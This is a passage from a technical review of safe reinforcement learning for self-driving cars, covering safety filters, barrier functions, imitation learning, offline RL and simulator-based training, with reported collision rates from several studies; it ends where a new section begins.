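At a junction, other cars can turn, stop or pull out, and a filter has to allow for all of these. *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) presents the approach of Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich, which uses *reachable sets*. A reachable set contains every position a road user could occupy at a given time.

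Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and can't brake or accelerate by more than 8 m/s². After one second it has covered between 16 and 24 metres, and after two seconds between 24 and 56. The width of this range grows with the square of the time, from 8 metres to 32. The SPOT software computes these ranges for the surrounding vehicles and keeps them small by using traffic rules to exclude some movements, such as reversing on a motorway.

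The filter then works as follows:

1. It generates a drivable path for each available manoeuvre, such as staying in lane or moving left.
2. It adds an emergency manoeuvre, usually braking to a stop, to the end of each path.
3. It rejects the manoeuvre if any part of this plan overlaps with another vehicle's reachable set at the same moment.
4. The learner chooses from the manoeuvres that remain.
5. If none remains, a fail-safe planner takes over. In the version for junctions, it carries out the emergency manoeuvre attached to the previous choice.

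Krasowski calls this *action masking*, because the learner can't choose an unsafe action. Other filters let the learner choose first, then replace an unsafe action with either an unrelated safe one or the nearest safe one.

Reachable sets can handle abrupt human decisions, which cause problems for methods like SafeOpt. If an oncoming driver may either turn or wait, the set contains both possibilities. The filter relies only on a limit to how sharply vehicles can accelerate, brake and turn, rather than on the assumption that a small change in the test car's speed will have only a small effect on the driver.

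### Barrier functions

A *control barrier function*, h, measures how much safety margin the car has left. It is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. For a parked lorry, h could be the distance to the lorry minus a buffer of 1 metre. The filter requires

h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ ρ × h(sₜ), with 0 ≤ ρ < 1

where ρ now sets how quickly the margin may shrink. With ρ = 0.8 and a margin of 5 metres, the car must still have at least 4 metres after the next step and 3.2 after the one after that. It can keep approaching, but it has to slow down as it does so, and h never becomes negative.

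*Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), from the group that trained a vehicle on the Tianjin campus, uses this condition in a method called SOAR-Flow. The learned policy proposes a target point up to 10 metres ahead. A *model predictive controller* then uses a model of the vehicle to plan steering and speed commands to reach it, carries out the first command, and plans again. The filter accepts the target if the predicted path meets the barrier condition at every step and ends in a region where a backup controller can keep the vehicle safe. Otherwise it searches for another target, such as a point on a route around the obstacle.

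The safety theorem has two main assumptions besides a safe start: the controller can always find an acceptable plan, and the real vehicle misses the barrier condition by at most ε per step. Then

h(sₜ) ≥ ρᵗ × h(s₀) − ε × (1 − ρᵗ) / (1 − ρ)

If the vehicle model is perfect, ε is zero and the margin never becomes negative when the controller checks it. If the model is wrong by up to 10 centimetres per step and ρ = 0.8, the lower bound approaches −0.1 / 0.2 = −0.5 metres, so the car could use up half of the 1-metre buffer around the lorry. With ρ = 0.95, the car approaches more cautiously but corrects errors more slowly. The bound then approaches −2 metres, so the buffer would no longer rule out a collision.

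In the MetaDrive simulator, the policy first imitated a controller with the same barrier condition in ten scenes, then practised for a million steps in 20 others. The total safety cost of this practice averaged 0.18 per run, compared with 0.85 for the best competing learner. One would expect zero from the theorem with ε = 0, so either an assumption failed occasionally or the simulator counted events that the barrier did not cover. After training, the policy completed every test in those 20 scenes without a violation, even with the filter's corrections switched off.

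Li and colleagues also trained a small uncrewed vehicle to drive around stationary obstacles, starting from 24 demonstrations by a human driver. On a figure-of-eight course, the learned policy finished in 15.4 seconds on average, compared with 16.7 for the fixed controller alone, and kept slightly more clearance. They then tested both on a bend with two obstacles, which the policy had never practised. The learned policy succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts and the fixed controller in 17. In one of its failures, the fixed controller hit the second obstacle, although it uses the same barrier condition as the filter.

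### Collisions in training, with and without a filter

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, from June 2026, compares several ways of training a car in the CARLA simulator. Eight times a second, the learner chooses to speed up, slow down, hold its speed or change lanes. A filter compares the gaps to the four nearest vehicles with their safe distances, then looks up the permitted actions in a fixed table. If it rejects the learner's action, another network, trained without that action, chooses instead. The full system has eleven such networks. An older filter uses a single network and tries the network's actions in order of preference until one is permitted.

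In the harder versions, cars in the next lane sometimes cut in deliberately when the learner comes near. The table shows the percentage of training episodes without a collision. (The paper once describes this measure as a number of collisions, but the values fit its formal definition as a rate.)

| Traffic | No filter | Lagrangian method | Older filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 0 | 89.5 | 100 | 100 |
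| Merging | 0 | 84.6 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Exiting | 0 | 18.6 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Two lanes, with cutting in | 0 | 79.2 | 75.5 | 100 |
| Merging, with cutting in | 4.7 | 5.7 | 36.4 | 100 |
| Exiting, with cutting in | 0 | 43.1 | 19.9 | 100 |

Comparing the two filters is more informative than comparing either one with the unfiltered learner, which crashed in nearly every episode. Both filters check safe distances, but the older one did badly when other cars cut in. Its success rate rose to between 83 and 99 per cent when the researchers added rules for interpreting traffic, including one that can count a car near the lane line as in both lanes. A filter that assigns each car to a single lane can overlook a car halfway through cutting in.

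The new filter had a perfect record in training but not in the tests. With cars cutting in, the trained car crashed in 5 to 7 per cent of test episodes in these three settings, and in three-lane traffic it crashed in 13.4 per cent. This is hard to explain, because the filter was active both times. The traffic was also slow for a highway, with the other cars starting at about 20 km/h and the learner limited to 36 km/h.

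Krasowski tested the reachable-set filter on recordings of German motorways, removing one car from each scene and giving the learner that car's starting point and destination. The learner caused no collisions while training with the filter, whereas a learner without the filter caused collisions during training and in about 1 per cent of test scenes afterwards. Training with the filter took a third as many steps, but each step took almost 50 times as long to compute, so training took about 16 times as long overall.

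At the Honda Research Institute, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) trained a simulated car to turn at a junction without signs or lights (*Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*). The learner could wait or set off at one of three accelerations. The filter predicted the movement of other cars at constant speed and surrounded each prediction with a margin that grew over time. Each network trained on 20,000 attempts, and the researchers report no collisions. By the rule of three, this puts the collision rate below about one in 6,700 attempts in that simulator. A human driver turns at thousands of junctions in a few years, so this record is too short to show that the car was safe enough for public roads.

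### What the zeros depend on

The highway and Munich filters received the exact positions of all nearby vehicles. On a road, a filter has only the output of its sensors and perception software. For part of the time before the Tempe crash, Uber's software classified Elaine Herzberg as a stationary object outside the car's path. That classification would not have caused a filter to brake.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose handling such errors through redundancy, with at least two independent systems able to detect any object. Their target is one death per billion hours of driving. Suppose each system has a 1 in 30,000 chance of a dangerous miss in any given hour. If the misses are independent, the chance that both occur in the same hour is about one in a billion, and about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to test each system, which is the same order of magnitude as their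 own estimate. But heavy rain can affect both a camera and a lidar, and then the two probabilities can no longer simply be multiplied.

Filters also depend on assumed limits to what other people will do. In the RSS example, the front car is assumed to brake at no more than 8 m/s². If it brakes at 10 m/s², it stops 5 metres sooner, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 23 km/h.

Isele and colleagues use statistics instead of a fixed limit. They assume that other drivers follow a known pattern and are not trying to cause a crash. The chance that any of m cars leaves its predicted region in the dangerous direction is then at most

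m / 2κ²

where κ is the width of the margin, measured in standard deviations of the cars' random movement. In their example κ is about 7.6, so the bound for one car is 0.9 per cent. To reduce it to one in a million, κ would have to be about 700. With the random variation of 3 metres in their example, the margin would be over 2 kilometres wide. The bound is so weak because it holds for almost any distribution, not just a bell curve.

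Some of the zero collision counts leave out collisions that other drivers cause. Krasowski excludes those in which another vehicle hits the learner from behind, which is reasonable in a simulator where the other cars follow recordings and can't react. RSS makes a similar distinction on principle. It is meant to ensure only that the car never causes a crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't prevent every one. This is a serious gap for a car in training. A learner that tries braking hard with nothing in front of it breaks no rule about the car ahead. If a motorcyclist then hits it from behind, as happened to Zoox's test cars, the motorcyclist would normally be responsible under RSS.

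A filter can protect the car only if a safe action exists. SOAR-Flow's theorem assumes that one does. In the June 2026 highway study, the lookup table always permits at least one action, but when all four gaps are too short, that action is to hold the current speed, which may still lead to a crash. Isele and colleagues' car starts from a standstill at the junction, where it can always wait.

The Munich group's method handles this better because every accepted plan includes an emergency manoeuvre, so the car has a safe action available before it needs one. That manoeuvre stays safe as long as the car started in a safe state and everyone stays within the assumed limits. The researchers left out junction scenes that began in an unsafe state and scenes in which another vehicle suddenly appeared close by before the first planning cycle ended, although such situations do occur on the road.

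### Too cautious to move

Allowing for a wider range of behaviour from other people makes a filter safer but leaves the car less room. If RSS allowed for the car in front stopping instantly, the safe distance at 20 m/s would grow from 43 to 68 metres. With cars 5 metres long, a lane's capacity would fall from about 1,500 cars an hour to under 1,000. In dense traffic, other drivers would also keep moving into the gap, and the car would have to brake each time.

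The effect is much stronger at junctions. Krasowski and two colleagues trained cars on recordings from three junctions in Aachen. One part of the filter checked distances within lanes, and the other let the car enter the junction only if no other vehicle could reach the area the car would cross. The table gives the range of results across the three junctions on scenes held back for testing.

| Filter | Collisions caused | Destination reached |
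|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4–7.2% | 44–75% |
| Lane check only | 1.9–4.6% | 55–76% |
| Junction check only | 2.4–4.9% | 30–52% |
| Both | 0% | 25–30% |

The lane check helped the learner reach its destination at two of the three junctions, probably because the learner had fewer bad options to try. With the junction check added, the car reached its destination less than a third of the time. The filter ignored right-of-way rules, so a car with priority still had to allow for every vehicle that might pull out. The researchers excluded a fourth, more complex junction because the filtered car mostly stopped there. They also removed pedestrians and cyclists from all the scenes, and including them would have left the car even less room.

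If the filter makes a learning car freeze at a junction, the car gains no experience of crossing it, so further training won't help.

Li, Yuan and colleagues call this the "freezing robot" problem in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025). Their filter simulates each proposed manoeuvre and checks it against the other cars' probable positions rather than every possible one. This leaves more room to merge, but the car can collide with another that moves unexpectedly. They report that violations in training fell but did not stop. Separately, their method sets a cost limit based on traffic density and the user's tolerance for risk.

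Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set reasonable limits, such as the hardest braking a car should allow for from the car in front. These limits would let traffic flow, but regulators would be accepting the risk of a crash whenever somebody exceeded them. Drivers already accept similar risks. In the motorway recordings, they sometimes followed more closely than the Munich filter permits.

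### When the learner depends on the filter

A filter that works well also keeps the learner from finding out what is dangerous. When Krasowski's team switched off the motorway filter after training, the two learners that had trained with it collided in 23 and 27 per cent of test scenes. Those that had trained without a filter had crashed in the simulator and learned from the penalties, and they collided in about 1 per cent.

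The team also tried the reverse, adding the filter only after training. These cars caused no collisions and reached their destination in 87 per cent of scenes, as often as the better of the two that had trained with the filter. Developers who train a car entirely in a simulator can therefore add the filter just before the car goes on the road, but those who train it on a real road need the filter from the start.

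Dependence on the filter can be dangerous even if the filter stays on permanently. A filter, like a safety driver, misses some dangerous actions, so the car is safer if its policy proposes fewer of them.

SOAR-Flow reduces the policy's dependence on the filter. Whenever the filter corrects an action, the system records both the proposed action and the one the vehicle carried out. It credits the reward to the action carried out, because that action produced the result, and trains the policy to propose something closer to the correction next time.

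Often the real mistake came earlier, such as entering a bend too fast. A further network therefore predicts how much the vehicle will need the filter from now on:

P = (1 − γ) × (i₀ + γi₁ + γ²i₂ + …)

Here iₖ is 1 if the filter intervenes k steps from now and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, P is 1 if the filter will intervene at every step, 0.1 if it will intervene only once, immediately, and 0.035 if it will intervene only once, ten steps from now. Training lowers P, which teaches the policy to slow down or move over before the filter has to act.

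The weight λ of both lessons depends on the average predicted need, P̄:

λ ← λ + η × (P̄ − κλ)

where η and κ are small positive constants, and the algorithm keeps λ within fixed limits. When the policy rarely needs help, λ shrinks towards zero. This matters because the filter's corrections are safe but not necessarily efficient, and a policy that kept imitating them might never find a faster safe route. The next table shows what happened in the simulator when Li and colleagues removed each lesson.

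| Version of SOAR-Flow | Share of actions corrected | Safe completion with corrections off |
|---|---|---|
| Without learning from corrections | 4.98% | 86.4% |
| Without predicting future corrections | 1.98% | 91.6% |
| Complete | 0.72% | 100% |

When an obstacle blocked one of the routes learned from the human driver, the correction rate on the physical vehicle was 4.3 per cent for a policy trained only by imitation and 0.7 per cent for SOAR-Flow. At ten decisions a second, that is one correction every 2.3 seconds for the imitation policy and one every 15 seconds for SOAR-Flow. Even in these tests with the filter off, the predictive controller turned the policy's targets into steering and speed commands, so the policy was not driving entirely alone.

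Simpler remedies use penalties or rewards. The Munich researchers penalized the learner 10 points at junctions whenever no ordinary action passed the filter. Li and colleagues also cite CBF-RL, which filters actions during training and rewards the learner for respecting the barrier, so that it can later act safely without corrections.

### A filter in commercial service

*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) describes a filter of this general kind in Waymo's driverless cars. A separate onboard system checks every path the main driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if a path would break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo considers this layer essential because it is hard to understand how a single large network turns sensor data into driving decisions.

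The layer does not follow the strict division that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2016. Waymo describes it as AI-based and says it draws on reinforcement learning, so part of the check is learned. The RSS proof covers only a fixed formula, so engineers have to test the learned part like any other neural network. The layer also checks driving software that is already good enough to carry passengers, whereas a car that had just begun to explore would propose bad paths far more often.

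## Learning from recorded driving without trial and error

The most direct way to avoid the risks of exploration is to learn from recordings of human drivers instead. Nobody is at risk until the trained policy first drives, and whether that drive is safe depends on how much the policy can learn from the recordings.

### Copying a human driver

*Behaviour cloning* treats driving as a prediction task. Engineers record what a driver saw and did at N moments, then train a network to predict the driver's action aₙ in each situation sₙ. Training minimises an error such as

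(1/N) × Σₙ |π(sₙ) − aₙ|²

The idea goes back to ALVINN, which Dean Pomerleau developed in the late 1980s. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe it as a single-hidden-layer network that turned a camera image and range-finder readings into a steering angle. It learned from simulated examples. Later researchers applied the same approach to an off-road robot and, with a much deeper network, to lane following with one camera.

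Behaviour cloning needs no reward, but its error measure does not account for danger. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of emergency braking. If a human driver stops 2 metres behind a queue, a plan that stops 3 metres earlier has the same squared error as one that stops 3 metres later, although the first is safe and the second hits the last car.

### How small errors compound

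A cloned policy's actions also affect its later inputs. If it steers slightly wrong, the car ends up somewhere the human driver never was, where the policy is more likely to make another mistake.

Suppose the policy errs with probability ε at each step as long as it stays in situations like the recorded ones. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it into unfamiliar territory and it gets every later step wrong. On a trip of T steps, a mistake at the first step then costs T steps, a mistake at the second costs T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is at most

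ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1) / 2

which is less than ε × T². Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, use ε × T² as the general bound for cloning. With ε = 0.001 and T = 600, a minute of driving at ten decisions a second, the bound is 360 wrong steps.

They prove a much better bound for a policy whose error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself:

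extra cost ≤ u × T × ε

u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound comes from starting with a trip driven entirely by the expert and handing it over to the learner one step at a time. Each step handed over adds at most u when the learner disagrees with the expert, or at most u × ε on average, so all T steps add at most u × ε × T on average. If the cost counts wrong actions, u is 1 and the bound for the same minute is 0.6.

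The bound depends heavily on u. If the cost counts the time the car spends in trouble and the expert needs 5 seconds to recover, u is 50 and the bound is 30. If no driver could recover from the mistake, u can be as large as T, and the bound is 360 again.

The quadratic bound is a worst case, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning can do better. They train the network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, and assume it can reproduce the expert's policy exactly. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the bound then grows only in proportion to T. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, clones did no worse on longer tasks once the scores were adjusted for length. But human drivers don't always act the same way in the same situation, and Foster and colleagues find that quadratic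 growth can be unavoidable for such experts.

Steering can make this problem worse because it is continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a clone's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look harmless. For example, if each step multiplies a deviation by 1.05, an error of 1 centimetre becomes 1.3 metres after 100 steps. Cloning avoids this exponential growth if the expert's data is spread widely enough around the usual path. In an unstable system, however, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out such growth.

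### What good drivers don't record

Careful drivers produce little of that spread. Suppose the recordings contain 10,000 moments from a left-hand bend.

| Situation in the bend | Correct steering | Recorded moments |
|---|---|---|
| Car in the middle of the lane | 3° left | 9,500 |
| Car 20 cm too far right | 4° left | 500 |
| Rear wheels sliding to the right | 10° right | 0 |

A simple rule fits everything in the recordings: the further right the car is, the more it should steer left. In a skid that carries the car to the right, this rule turns the wheels further left and tightens the spin, when the driver needs to steer right. The training error doesn't reveal the problem because it is an average over recorded moments, none of which is a skid. Another thousand hours of careful driving would only add more examples without skids.

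Near misses are absent from recorded driving for the same reason. A driver who always stays two seconds behind the car ahead never shows how to brake when the gap is half a second.

Engineers can fill some of these gaps by paying drivers to skid on a closed track, or by using recordings of takeovers in test cars. But they have to know which situations the car will end up in when it follows the policy.

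### Letting the learner find its own mistakes

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the method that Ross and colleagues proposed for finding those situations. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. An expert drives, and the learner clones the recordings.
2. The learner drives. At each moment the expert indicates what they would have done, but the car follows the learner.
3. The algorithm adds these new examples to all the earlier ones and trains the learner again.
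4. It repeats steps 2 and 3.

The training data thus comes to include the situations that the learner's own errors produce, each with the expert's correction.

Ross and colleagues tested this in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. The learner was a simple linear formula that steered from a small image of the track, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. When the human player drove all the laps, extra laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained hardly any recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never after 15.

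The kart could learn this way because the game put it back in the middle of the track after every fall. A car on a road would have to make its mistakes in traffic, so DAgger brings back the risk that cloning avoids. The early rounds are the most dangerous, because the first policies make the most mistakes. The expert can drive part of the time, but the recordings then contain fewer of the learner's own mistakes.

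Human experts also struggle with the second step. Zhang and Cho point out that people steer poorly when the car doesn't respond to their corrections, and that constant labelling soon exhausts them.

SafeDAgger adds a second network that predicts when the learner is about to deviate from the expert. It counts a situation as unsafe if their steering angles would differ by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). When the second network predicts an unsafe situation, the expert drives, and the method adds only these moments to the training data. The expert therefore labels far fewer examples, and the learner trains mostly on situations it handles poorly.

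Zhang and Cho trained policies on seven tracks in a racing simulator and tested them on three others, with and without traffic. A policy trained only to imitate the expert completed its laps when the second network could hand control to the expert, which happened 7 per cent of the time on empty tracks and 11 per cent in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy drove perfectly without the expert's help.

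The expert was a program with access to every car's position, and it could take over instantly. In another run, the second network predicted deviations one second ahead, with similar results, but a safety driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react would still be too late. The definition of "unsafe" also ignores braking, so a car that drives straight at a queue without slowing down counts as matching the expert. The second network also learns from data, so it may miss the situations that are new to both networks.

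### Estimating the value of actions

Cloning can at best match the drivers it copies. *Offline reinforcement learning* is designed to improve on them without any new driving. It uses a critic, as Kendall and colleagues' car did, but trains the critic on a fixed set of recordings.

Suppose one recorded driver waits behind a slow lorry and then takes the correct exit, while another overtakes at once but misses the exit. The critic can learn that overtaking at once saves time and that taking the exit is worth more than missing it. The new policy can then overtake at once and still take the exit, which neither driver did.

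The critic also assigns values to actions nobody took, and these values can be wrong. Suppose it correctly values braking behind a stopped car at 5 but overestimates swerving onto the verge at 9, because no recording shows a car doing this. The policy will then choose to swerve. A car that explores would try swerving, crash and correct the estimate, but a fixed set of recordings has no example that would correct it.

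*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) deals with such guesses by distrusting them. While training the critic, it adds a penalty to the usual prediction error:

α × ( log Σₐ e^Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action) )

where α sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the part in brackets is log(e⁵ + e⁹) − 5, or about 4.0. If the estimate for swerving falls to 3, it drops to about 0.1. Training therefore pushes down the value of unrecorded actions until they no longer look better than recorded ones.

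*From Imitation to Optimization* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) compared CQL with cloning by training both on the same Waymo recordings, about 200,000 scenes of nine seconds each. The trained policies then drove in a simulator through 1,000 scenes that were not in the training data.

| | Success | Collision | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, simple network | 5.2% | 45.8% | 32.1% |
| Cloning, separate processing of cars, lanes and route | 11.5% | 39.2% | 15.6% |
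| Cloning, transformer network | 17.3% | 31.1% | 0.7% |
| CQL, same transformer network | 54.4% | 4.1% | 0.0% |

With the same network and data, CQL had about an eighth as many collisions. Guillen-Perez credits CQL's ability to recover from small errors and stay out of unfamiliar situations. But CQL also learned from a reward that penalized a short time to collision, which the clones lacked, so its pessimism may not explain the whole gain. CQL still collided in 4.1 per cent of nine-second scenes, or once every three to four minutes.

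Pessimism has a drawback too. In the skid, steering right is an unrecorded action, so CQL lowers its estimated value along with those of actions that would make the skid worse. CQL keeps the car close to situations the recordings cover, but doesn't provide a way to recover when the car is far outside them.

Recordings of the best drivers are therefore not necessarily the best for offline learning. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) trained camera-based policies that were safer and more efficient than policies trained by imitation. The results depended strongly on the mixture of driving policies that collected the data, and the paper gives no general rule for choosing that mixture.

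### Assumptions about the data

Turchetta and colleagues considered learning from recorded data as a way to avoid exploration, but rejected it because it requires strong assumptions about how the world behaves and how the data was collected. They describe these assumptions as "neither verifiable nor easily satisfied in practice". Their own experiments did use an algorithm designed for recorded data, but the learner gathered its data by acting.

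The usual assumption about data collection is that there is a number C such that, for every situation and action,

how often the new policy meets it ≤ C × how often the recordings contain it

The theorems' error bounds grow with C. If a situation occurs once in 1,000 steps under the new policy but once in 10 million in the recordings, C must be at least 10,000. If it never occurs in the recordings, no value of C is large enough. Engineers can't check the assumption from the recordings alone, because they would have to know which situations the new policy will lead the car into.

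This objection is a convincing reason not to treat such a theorem as proof that a car is safe. It is a weaker reason to reject learning from recorded driving as a first stage of training, because nobody is hurt if the assumption fails while the policy is still on a computer, and engineers can test the policy before it reaches a road.

### What happens when the clone drives

An *open-loop* test shows the policy recorded moments and compares its plans with what the human driver did or with a set of rules. The plans don't change what the policy sees next. In *closed-loop simulation*, the policy's actions move the car, so errors can build up. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that open-loop tests can't measure accumulating errors or the policy's ability to recover.

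Results in open-loop and closed-loop tests can differ greatly. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate human driving, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of recordings. In open-loop tests, predictions of the car's position three seconds ahead kept improving with more data, though they estimate that another 5 per cent improvement would take 273,000 more hours. In closed-loop tests on two simulated highway routes with little traffic, the average distance before the car left the road stopped improving after 256 hours of data, at about 1 kilometre, or 36 seconds of driving at 100 km/h. Neither larger networks nor training images altered to resemble the simulator's helped.

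More data sometimes keeps helping for longer. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports that closed-loop results kept improving as training error fell.

But more of the same data may not teach the policy what to watch for. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained clones on up to about 80,000 Waymo scenes, but closed-loop results levelled off at around 20,000. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to read the networks' predictions of where nearby vehicles would go from their internal signals. In near-collisions, the networks identified the critical vehicle too late. The policies also drove worse when the researchers removed other vehicles at random, although emptier roads should be easier. Jeon and colleagues note that most driving data shows people driving straight ahead in uneventful traffic.

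A policy that seems to drive almost as well as a human in open-loop tests can still fail at an ordinary turn. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collected 269 turns from three closed-loop simulators built from real recordings. The table compares four leading models with the recorded human drive. NAVSIM, a widely used test, scores four-second plans at or near recorded positions.

| | NAVSIM score | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
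|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Human recording | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

On NAVSIM's own turns, 86 to 95 per cent of these models' plans succeeded. Their ranking in AlpaSim is the exact reverse of their ranking in NAVSIM, partly because models do best in the simulator their developers worked with, and garage's developers worked with AlpaSim. Across all six released models in the study, only about a tenth of the failed turns ended in an at-fault collision with another vehicle.

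The study also found that, inside junctions, garage's plans strayed more than a metre from the human path in 2 to 3 per cent of moments when it started from the human driver's positions, and in 12 per cent when it started from its own. Rotating the car by only 4 degrees at the junction entry made three of the policies fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed, though only in one direction for each policy. Correcting each plan instead by the car's heading error, typically less than 2 degrees, made about half of the failed turns succeed.

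Training longer on recorded driving can make a car drive worse. In *Lao Siji* (2026), extra imitation training gave the lowest open-loop error among a group of related variants but added the most at-fault failures in closed loop.

Dangerous situations are even harder. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) reports that an imitation-trained planner succeeded 29.4 per cent of the time on 280 safety-relevant events reconstructed from real driving. Gao and colleagues cite a comparison across 28 types of event, where the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62 per cent of cases and a planner with hand-written rules succeeded in 81 per cent.

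Recorded driving is still useful as a starting point. Gao and colleagues took an open-source lane-keeping model not designed for turns at junctions and trained 5 per cent of its weights on driving logs. Its pass rate in AlpaSim rose from 19 to 51 per cent, and then to 76 per cent after further training with DAgger in the simulator.

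## Exploring in simulation instead of on the road

In a simulator, a car can miss its turn or hit a lorry thousands of times without harming anyone. Turchetta and colleagues accept that simulation helps, but they assume in premise 2 that much of the training still has to happen on a physical car. Simulators have improved a great deal since their paper was written in 2020, so this premise needs checking against what developers do now.

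### Four kinds of simulator

Every driving simulator repeatedly computes the next state of the road from the current state and the car's action. Simulators differ mainly in how they compute it and in whether other road users respond to the car.

| Kind | Source of the next state | Other road users |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | Physics equations, often in a game engine | Follow programmed rules |
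| Replayed logs | Recorded positions of everyone but the learner | Repeat the recording |
| Reconstructed scenes | A 3D model made from recorded camera images | Usually repeat the recording |
| Learned world model | A neural network that predicts what follows an action | React as the network predicts |

CARLA and MetaDrive are hand-built. Many scenes reconstructed from recorded images use *3D Gaussian splatting*, which fills a space with soft-edged blobs of colour and adjusts them until the rendered view matches the images. The computer can then show the street from positions where the camera never was.

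*RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies drawbacks in each approach to simulating what the car sees. Game engines often oversimplify how other people behave, reconstructions are complex and costly, and learned world models are hard to keep consistent over long sequences and across several camera views.

### Why replayed traffic is not enough

Waymo compares driving among replayed traffic to stepping into a video, because the surrounding cars move but don't react to the learner. Suppose a recorded car travels at 15 metres per second with another car 10 metres behind it at the same speed. The learner takes the first car's place and slows to 10 metres per second for a pedestrian. A real driver behind would brake, but the replayed car hits the learner two seconds later, and the learner receives a penalty for a sensible decision. The learner can also avoid a penalty for a bad decision.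 If the recorded driver behind gave way, the replayed car does too, however aggressively the learner merges.

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used replayed traffic for an early large-scale test of reinforcement learning combined with imitation. They had more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. Their policy maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] + λ × E[ log π(human action | s) ]

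The first term is the reward the car earns in the simulator, and the second rewards it for choosing what the human driver chose. In situations that the recordings don't cover, only the first term guides the policy. The simulator reward is zero unless the car comes within a metre of another road user or the edge of the road, and it falls further below zero as the car gets closer.

The next table shows the percentage of scenes in which each policy hit something or left the road. All four policies trained on the hardest tenth of the scenes.

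| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance compared with human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation in the simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Combined | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The combined policy failed 38 per cent less often in the hardest scenes than the best imitation-based alternative. Across all scenes, it did no better than imitation in the simulator and drove a shorter distance.

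Lu and colleagues also sorted 40 of the combined policy's failures by cause. In 15 of them, a replayed road user hit the car after the car had left its recorded path. The short scenes and the imitation term were meant to keep the car close to that path, where the replay is still realistic. Staying close makes the simulator more trustworthy but limits what the car can try.

### Crashing in reconstructed streets

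Lu and colleagues' policy received the positions of other vehicles directly. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that drives from camera images. They collected 2,000 hours of human driving and selected 4,305 clips of dense traffic with a high risk of collision. They reconstructed each clip with Gaussian splatting, used 3,968 for training and kept 337 for testing.

The network first learned to recognise roads and vehicles, then to imitate the human drivers. Finally, it practised in the reconstructions, with penalties for collisions and for straying too far from the human path. This last stage worked best with four reinforcement learning updates for every imitation update. The resulting policy collided in about 30 of the 337 test scenes, a ratio of 0.089. The ratio was 0.143 with reinforcement learning alone in that stage, 0.229 with imitation alone, and 0.270 for the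 best competing imitation method.

The reconstructions work only near the recorded drive. If the car strays too far, the images become noisy, so RAD ends the episode. The car therefore can't practise recovering from large errors, which recordings of good drivers also fail to teach. Rendering is also weak for pedestrians, whose bodies change shape as they walk, and for scenes in low light, so it is poorly suited to cases like that of Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing a road on foot in the evening.

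RAD-2 simulates driving without rendering images. The car's perception software converts camera images into an overhead map of the scene, and the simulator shifts and rotates this map as the learner leaves the recorded path. One network, first trained to imitate about 50,000 hours of driving, proposes several paths, and a second learns from simulated driving which path turns out best. The first network also learns to propose slower or faster versions of its paths.

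RAD-2 had a collision rate of 23.4 per cent in 512 difficult test scenes, compared with 53.3 per cent for the strongest imitation-trained planner. Its at-fault collision rate was 9.2 per cent, compared with 26.4 per cent. About three-fifths of RAD-2's collisions were therefore not its fault, and some of these probably happened because replayed traffic cannot brake in response to the car. In a separate test with reconstructed images, RAD-2 collided in 25.0 per cent of scenes and the original RAD in 28.1 per cent.

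### Traffic that reacts

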